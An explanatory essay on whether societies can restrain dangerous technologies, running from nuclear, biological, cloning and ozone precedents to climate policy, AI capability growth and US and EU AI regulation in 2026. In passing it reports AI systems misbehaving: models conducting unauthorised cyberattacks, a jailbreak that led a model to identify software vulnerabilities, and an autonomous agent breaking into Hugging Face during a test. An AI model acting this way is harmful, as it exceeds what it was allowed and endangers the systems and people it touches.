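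An earlier attempt shows how easily one group can undermine voluntary secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. But in 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers. Journals recorded when they received each paper, so that the scientists would still get credit for it after the war. Grace suggests that AI researchers could copy this arrangement.

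### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, the only success in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries later banned cloning human babies, though the US Congress debated a ban without passing one. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning on a divided vote. Several groups have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has produced evidence.

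Technical difficulty is no longer the only obstacle to cloning a person. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys from the cells of a fetus, after transferring 79 embryos. A team willing to accept a similar failure rate in women might succeed, but many pregnancies would end in miscarriage and some of the children would probably be very sick. Demand is also small, because most people who want a child can have one in other ways.

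Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued cloning and human gene editing, even without an explicit agreement. She compares this to how people avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street. No treaty forbids it, but everyone knows it is not done. A norm like this works well on people who care what others think of them.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Either he did not care enough about disapproval to hold back, or he expected admiration. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the girls took an unknown risk for very little benefit. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none stopped him or raised the alarm publicly.

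The response was much stronger than the safeguards had been. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. No birth is known to have followed.

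A norm can therefore survive a violation if the violator is punished. But a technology that few people want may attract investors a decade later, and pressure on this norm is growing. In 2025, American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, and professional societies in gene and cell therapy responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA twists to the right. Scientists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and in principle they could one day build a whole bacterium from them.

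In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The group thought building one would take at least a decade. It recommended that scientists not try, and that funders not pay for it, unless convincing evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

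Some of those who signed the warning had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a grant to work towards one and gave up the project. Her sacrifice is better evidence of restraint than a promise from somebody who had no such plans.

Scientists have since turned to debating the intermediate steps toward a mirror bacterium, including at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One disputed step is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could produce such drugs far more easily than chemists can, but would also bring a mirror bacterium much closer. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who works on mirror molecules, has argued against halting such research, partly because a complete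 mirror organism is still so far away.

The campaign against mirror bacteria has so far shown that scientists can agree to hold back from a dangerous technology before it exists. They have not yet faced much temptation to break that agreement, since nobody can build a mirror bacterium today or expects to make much money from the bacterium itself.

### What lasting restraint has needed

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them.

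| Case | Military value | Can others see a violation? | Capable actors | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very high | Often, through tests and large plants | Dozens of states | An ally's protection | Since 1970, with a few failures |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Rarely | Most industrial states | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
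| Recombinant DNA | Unclear at the time | Mostly when scientists published | A small number of laboratories | Safer experiments | About 7 months, followed by rules |
| Human cloning | Very low | Probably, after a birth | Many laboratories | Other fertility treatment | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
| Gene-edited babies | Low | Only if someone talks | Many laboratories and clinics | Embryo screening | Broken in 2018, then largely restored |
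| Mirror bacteria | Low, since they could infect the user | Unclear | None yet | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Since 2024, and barely tested |

Military value alone does not explain which efforts at restraint succeeded. The nuclear bomb is the most powerful weapon on the list, yet restraint over its spread has lasted for more than half a century. Biological weapons were less attractive to most governments, but a superpower still broke the ban on a huge scale. The difference is probably due to detection and incentives. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium usually takes conspicuous plants, while a factory for anthrax looks much like a factory for vaccines. Many countries that gave up the bomb also got an ally's protection in exchange.

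Where nobody could check for violations, restraint lasted mainly when few people wanted the technology, as with human cloning. Six cases are too few to establish a general law, especially since they were chosen partly for their fame. But the pattern fits what game theory would predict. Restraint can last when demand is weak or inspection is good, but it is likely to fail when demand is strong and inspection is poor.

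Efforts to restrain AI cannot rely on weak demand. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned no money during development. Unlike a half-built bomb, each generation of AI models brings in money that helps to pay for the next. Restraint was also easier when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology, and Maas considers both conditions weaker or absent for AI.

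Inspection is more promising. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a hidden laboratory, and only a few companies and countries have enough of them. This makes frontier AI more like uranium enrichment than biological weapons. An agreement could also offer countries a substitute, as when South Korea accepted protection instead of building a bomb. A country might give up building the most powerful systems if it could count on sharing the benefits of another country's. As with a security guarantee, this would depend on whether the country could trust the promise.

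The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once an AI model exists, because a thief who steals the trained model can copy it as often as he likes, which is impossible with plutonium. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so more groups become able to build a given system. Centrifuges had a similar effect on uranium enrichment by making plants smaller and easier to hide, but that change took decades.

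Nuclear diplomats also had the advantage that everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, so they could argue about who should have it without arguing about whether it worked. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible or would be dangerous, and governments may not be sure until it is too late to hold back. A demonstration is not always necessary, since biologists agreed not to create mirror bacteria before any disaster, but they were giving up far less than an AI company would.

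The largest difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is how much failure the world can tolerate. Nuclear restraint did not prevent the invention of the bomb, and five more countries acquired and kept nuclear weapons after Kennedy's warning. People still count it as a success because each new nuclear power made the world more dangerous without ending it. If the fear about superintelligence is right, the first uncontrolled system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. An agreement against building superintelligence would have to work better than the NPT has, or last long enough for researchers to make such systems safe.

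## Can policy turn around an industry that is already large?

The chemical and fossil fuel industries may be closer precedents for restraining AI companies than mirror bacteria are, because AI companies already have customers, staff and data centres. Nobody has built mirror bacteria, so giving them up did not require closing any factories.

A large industry is hard to turn around partly because its owners have already spent their money. Suppose a new coal plant has to earn £60 per megawatt-hour of electricity to cover construction, fuel and wages, while a new solar farm has to earn £45. An investor deciding what to build will choose solar. But fuel and wages cost the coal plant only £35, and the owner of a finished plant can't recover the construction money, so she will keep running it at any price above £35. If the plant emits a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a carbon tax of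 £11 a tonne would raise its running cost to £46, more than the £45 a new solar farm has to earn.

The benefits of closing the plant may also be larger than the costs but spread much more thinly. Suppose 10,000 workers would each lose £20,000, and 20 million people would each gain £15 from cleaner air. Closure would bring a net gain of £100 million, but many of the workers would protest against it and hardly anyone else would campaign for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily when each member has a lot at stake. Customers may also oppose closure if they have already spent money on products that depend on the industry, such as a family with a long commute and a new petrol car.

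### From a hypothesis to a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were stable and did not burn. That stability lets them drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

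The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but industry found other uses for the chemicals, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in under two decades.

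In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month. Because the evidence might change, the negotiators let members vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, without every country having to ratify the change. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

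CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. A UN-backed scientific panel expects it to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

### The world without a treaty

Researchers use a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate what would have happened if CFCs had stayed legal. They replace the real emissions with those they think industry would have produced without controls, then run the model forward. The model calculates how the chemicals react with ozone, how much less sunlight the thinner ozone layer absorbs, and how the resulting change in temperature alters the winds that carry the chemicals.

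Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, assumed that production would have grown by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By that year, sunlight in Washington burns skin in about five minutes. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing within five years because the air has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole.

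CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, but a science blog post, *It's official*, points out that the simulation omits the effect of the extra CFCs on sea surface temperature.

A more important weakness, for judging what the treaty achieved, is the assumption that CFC production would have grown every year until 2065. People would surely have stopped at some point as the damage grew. The 67% is therefore the damage from uncontrolled production, which is probably more than the Montreal Protocol prevented. If governments would otherwise have agreed on a treaty in 2000, the 1987 protocol gained 13 years. Even that would be valuable, because CFCs released in those years would have kept destroying ozone for much of this century.

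Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it has. He added that he had been "pretty naive about the politics".

### Why the chemical companies gave way

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fought regulation for years. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody had a reason to buy them. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. The prospect of a treaty made it worth developing the substitutes that made the treaty easier to sign.

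The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, first in CFCs and then in products containing them. A country that hoped to gain by selling cheap refrigerators full of CFCs would have lost most of its foreign customers. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade, which moved the situation closer to an assurance game, where each country does best to join if enough others do. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch away from CFCs.

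The United States also had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did. Its government estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to Americans than giving up CFCs would cost. Climate change is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to other countries.

Cheating on the protocol has been possible but hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Scientists used air monitors in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Many of the substitutes for CFCs were strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the protocol's members agreed to reduce those too.

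### How much cooler the forecast has become

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, with each country setting its own emissions target. Forecasts at the time were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025).

The table compares the main projections in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest Emissions Gap Report, published in October 2026, with those of a group of independent analysts. The UNEP figures come from The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), and the analysts' figures come from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

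| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The forecast has fallen by 0.2 to 0.7°C since 2015 when compared with UNEP's figure for current policies. If the older range was based on countries keeping their promises, it is fairer to compare it with 2.6°C, which gives a fall of 0.4 to 0.9°C.

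Some of this improvement comes from a change in method. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, attributes 0.1°C of that drop to the change. The outlook has also stopped improving. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies is slightly higher than it was in 2021, and its analysts say that for five years, retreat in some countries has offset progress in others.

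### Policy, technology and slower growth

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and the mid-2010s, and by 0.8% a year after that. If the old rate had continued for another ten years, the 2025 total would have been about 64 billion tonnes.

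Climate policy doesn't account for the whole difference. Emissions grow at roughly the rate of economic growth minus the rate at which emissions per unit of output fall. Suppose the economy grows by 4% a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 2.3%, so emissions rise by 1.7%. If growth then slows to 3.1% and nothing else changes, emissions rise by only 0.8%, without any change in climate policy. The economy of China, the world's largest emitter, slowed sharply over this period.

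Cheaper technology also caused much of the change. Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a Chinese-language report on UNEP's findings, says that the world added seven times as much solar capacity between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters had expected in 2015, and that solar and wind power prevented 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025.

But cheap solar panels are themselves partly a result of policy. German subsidies created much of the early market for panels, and support from the Chinese state helped to build the factories that made them cheap. Most of the benefit of the German subsidies came later, when people in other countries bought panels they could not have afforded before, so a study of German emissions would miss it. Clean technology can now spread with much less help. In its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), the Energy Transitions Commission judges that American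 federal policy has kept the country's transition from speeding up but has not stopped it. The commission considers old equipment the harder problem, above all the coal plants of Asia, whose owners are in the same position as the woman with the £35 running costs.

Studies of particular policies find modest direct effects. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations and found that policies aimed at electricity cut that sector's emissions by an average of 9% from their estimated level without the policies. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that carbon taxes, emissions trading and similar measures cut emissions by 5% to 13%. UNEP warned that these results come from particular countries and periods and may not hold elsewhere.

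### Sixty-three large cuts

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (*Science*, 2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues used machine learning to search the records of 41 countries for sudden drops in emissions from electricity, industry, buildings or transport. They then checked which of about 1,500 policies had come into force around the same time.

A fall in emissions counted as a drop only if it exceeded any fall in comparable countries. If a country's electricity emissions fall from 100 to 60 while those of similar countries fall from 100 to 90, the method attributes the extra cut of 30 to something that happened only in that country.

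Stechemesser and colleagues found 63 large cuts in emissions that policy could explain, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bans and subsidies seldom led to a large cut on their own, but they often did when combined with a tax or a carbon price. Britain set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013 while also subsidising renewable energy, and later announced a date for the end of coal power. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and about 5% in 2018. As in the example of the two power plants, a carbon price makes an old plant unprofitable and a ban discourages anyone from building another.

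The 4% success rate that a fatalist could get by dividing the 63 cuts by the 1,500 policies may understate how many policies worked. Many of the cuts followed several policies at once, and the method can't detect a policy that works gradually, as most research funding does.

The study may also overstate the effect of policy. Xinhua, apparently describing the same study, reports that the researchers found 69 large cuts, of which 63 came within two years of a new or stronger policy. But new policies are common enough that some cuts would follow one by chance. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, about half of all two-year periods in any sector would contain at least one, so about 36 of the 69 cuts would come shortly after a policy by chance alone. The reported 63 is much higher, so policy probably did cause many of the cuts, but some of the 63 are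 likely to be coincidences.

### The prevention paradox

Preventing a disaster also removes the best evidence that it was coming. People often call this the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase in 1981 to describe how a measure can save many lives across a population while offering little to each participant.

The standard example is the year-2000 problem. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900 and get date calculations wrong. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

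Many of the engineers who did the repairs believe they averted a disaster. They had set the clocks forward on test machines and watched programs fail. Some faults they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a screening test for Down's syndrome.

Sceptics reply that Italy and Russia started late and spent little but also had few serious failures, as did many small firms that had done almost nothing. Places that took fewer precautions are the right ones to examine, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because an Italian bank could install American software that its makers had already repaired, and Russia depended less on computers.

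Each side may be right about part of the spending. Repairing banks, telephone networks and power stations in advance probably prevented serious trouble, while the owners of less important machines could have waited to see what broke. The quiet New Year doesn't settle whether the danger was real, since it would have been just as quiet if the danger had been imaginary. The failures on the test machines are better evidence, because engineers recorded them before anyone had repaired the programs.

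The paradox has had little effect on ozone policy because the Antarctic hole still opens every year and scientists can measure the chlorine that causes it. With climate policy, people see the floods and heatwaves that governments failed to prevent, but not those that another half a degree of warming would have caused.

### A target missed and a forecast lowered

UNEP now says that the world has lost the chance to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries but rose by 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, the world would have to cut its emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, and countries have promised cuts of 11% to 15%. The gap between what governments promise and what their policies would achieve has narrowed, largely because the United States left the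 Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its promise, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

This supports pessimism about governments, but it doesn't show that their efforts were futile. One target can no longer be met, but other outcomes are still open. UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Warming would be 0.7°C lower if governments kept every promise they have already made than if they continued with current policies. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, blamed procrastination for the missed target but said it was "not time to throw in the towel". How the public will respond to such news is less certain. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy,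 not to arms'* (2026) criticised an earlier UNEP report for saying too little about solutions.

Partial success is worth having here because less warming generally means less damage, although some losses, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, may be sudden and irreversible. It can also lead to something better. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was only a partial success at first, because halving CFC production would have let chlorine keep building up in the atmosphere. It became a solution three years later, when its members agreed to stop production altogether.

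## Can governments act fast enough?

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after two chemists first proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone, and they still acted in time. Many people doubt that governments will have anything like 13 years to respond to AI. They may accept that governments could control AI in principle, but still expect each law to come too late for the systems it should have governed.

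Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI describes this problem in the United States. Two years before the report, most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. Models have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and members of Congress still do not agree on what a federal law should contain.

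Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve the problem, because of what is known as Collingridge's dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it. A city in 1905 could easily have planned its streets around trams, but nobody knew much about the smog and traffic deaths that cars would cause. By 1965 people knew about both, but half the city's residents lived in suburbs that they could not leave without a car.

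Collingridge believed control was still possible. He thought experts would never forecast a technology's effects reliably, so he advised societies to prefer choices they could easily reverse if those choices turned out to be wrong.

### How far AI moves in 36 months

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter time horizon, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When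 AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/d) over a 36-month legislative process.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 hours, nearly a working week |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 hours, about 13 working weeks |

The record so far is closer to the second row. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years, and possibly more, because METR's tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

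However, task length doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals, and a model gets credit for a given length even if it fails half the tasks of that length. A model that could do a month of bookkeeping would be less dangerous than one that could do an afternoon's work on a deadly virus. Danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well its potential victims have prepared. The danger might rise slowly for years and then jump, for instance if models became able to do AI research without people. The doubling times show only that a rule written around what today's models can do will soon be out of date.

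### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the pessimists' case, because the EU started early and went through the full legislative process.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 51 |
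| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk uses | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 87 |

The Commission built its proposal around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or helping the police, and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to add a chapter on such models. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 500-fold in the 63 months between the proposal and the start of enforcement against the makers of those models.

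The dates in the last two rows of the table were originally earlier. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay took about eight months to pass, compared with 39 months for the original duties.

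The EU can legislate faster than it did with the AI Act. The Commission proposed a common Covid certificate for travellers in March 2021, a month before it proposed the Act, and the law was in use by 1 July. The certificate was a much simpler measure, and almost every government wanted tourists back before the summer. A law on AI might move at a similar speed after a frightening accident, though Collingridge's dilemma suggests this could be a bad time to start drafting one.

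The EU's five years of negotiation gave the Commission lasting powers over general-purpose models. It can now demand documents from a model's maker, test the model, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold. The EU therefore doesn't need another five years of negotiation to cover a new model or adjust the threshold. The Commission has had these powers only since August, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

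### Eighteen days in June

The United States has moved much faster when Congress had already given an agency the power to act. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' access to the chips that train and run AI models in October 2022. The main rules took effect within two weeks. Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and the department took a year to restrict those too.

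On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

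At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for everybody. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

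The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes his demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access, and says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence.

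Lawyers questioned both grounds. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other experts said the export rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use Fable. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on Anthropic's servers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the second ground concerns users from a list of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

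Lutnick allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Access returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and more help in testing them. The order affected its main rival too. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was complying with a similar request to release its new models first to a small group of partners.

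It is harder to say whether the suspension made anyone safer. Fable had shown how an attack would work for only one vulnerability, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order took very little away from attackers. Anthropic was not a neutral source, since it was losing business every day that the models were off. But the government published no evidence when it acted, and Hoefer (2026) observed in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything the public knew was second-hand.

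Hoefer distinguishes two tests that officials might have applied. They could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which would restrict few models. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is, which could cover nearly every frontier model. He takes the broader test seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. A government laboratory already tests frontier models before release, but Hoefer found no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

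The suspension shows that a government can act against a frontier model within days. It also shows why people want legislation even when officials already have emergency powers. Lutnick acted against one company, on disputed legal authority, and the company says he did not explain his reasons in detail. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked him in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026) whether he had sent such letters to other developers and whether he planned a general rule with public consultation. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later introduced bills of their own.

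### Laws that need no rewriting

Parliaments require drug companies to show a regulator that each new medicine is safe and effective. This requirement applies even to drugs that nobody had imagined when they passed the law, so parliaments do not need to pass a new law for each one. Legislators can do something similar for AI in several ways, and most serious proposals combine them.

A standing power lets an agency act when it sees a danger, as the Commerce Department did in June. A trigger makes duties start automatically when a model passes a measurable threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ calculations. Incident duties require companies to report accidents and near misses, so officials learn about problems while they are still small. Licensing forbids an activity until the regulator approves it.

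Licensing also changes who benefits from a slow government. Suppose a regulator needs nine months to decide whether a model is safe. If companies may release models until somebody stops them, the public is exposed to the model for those nine months, whereas companies that need permission first have to hold the model back until the regulator decides. That delay can also do real harm by keeping something useful from people, as it may have with the strep A vaccines.

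Triggers, by contrast, are quick and predictable but go out of date. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold that covers every dangerous model today will miss some equally capable ones later unless an agency can lower it.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in late 2026 rely on different combinations of these methods.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
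|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |
| When the government can step in | After a serious incident | When the commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Before development and again before release |
| What it can do | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Refuse approval; superintelligence is banned outright |
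| Other duties | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | Independent audits, safety assessments, incident reports | Pause advanced development until a new department makes rules |
| Status as December began | In a House committee | Introduced; sponsors still revising it | Introduced in both chambers |

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

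The bill's financial thresholds could leave another gap. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If regulators counted each new model as a separate system, the newest and most capable one would be exempt because it would have no earnings from the previous year. The penalty for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, would ruin a small company, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for quite a while.

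The FRONTIER Act would reach further into a company by letting the commerce secretary restrict models that are still in training or used only internally. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Its weak point is the word "imminent", because the secretary might act too late by waiting for clear evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but might lose in court by acting sooner. Westover and Sheffield's objection to judging models case by case has some force here.

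Obernolte and Trahan also have to settle what happens to state laws. The original bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and similar matters. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but its text had not appeared a week later.

The Sanders-Casar bill avoids the problem of late evidence by starting with a pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and would need its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

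The problem with the bill is its definitions. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, which include deceiving humans and helping people design biological weapons. Depending on how much deception or help counts, the ban could cover models that people already use. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence itself include the ability to speed up AI research. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

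All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Lieu has argued that his bill is simple enough to pass before January.

### How governments could lose the option

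Even a law passed quickly will fail if governments no longer have the means to enforce it. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) asks what could stop governments from restraining AI if they later became convinced that they had to.

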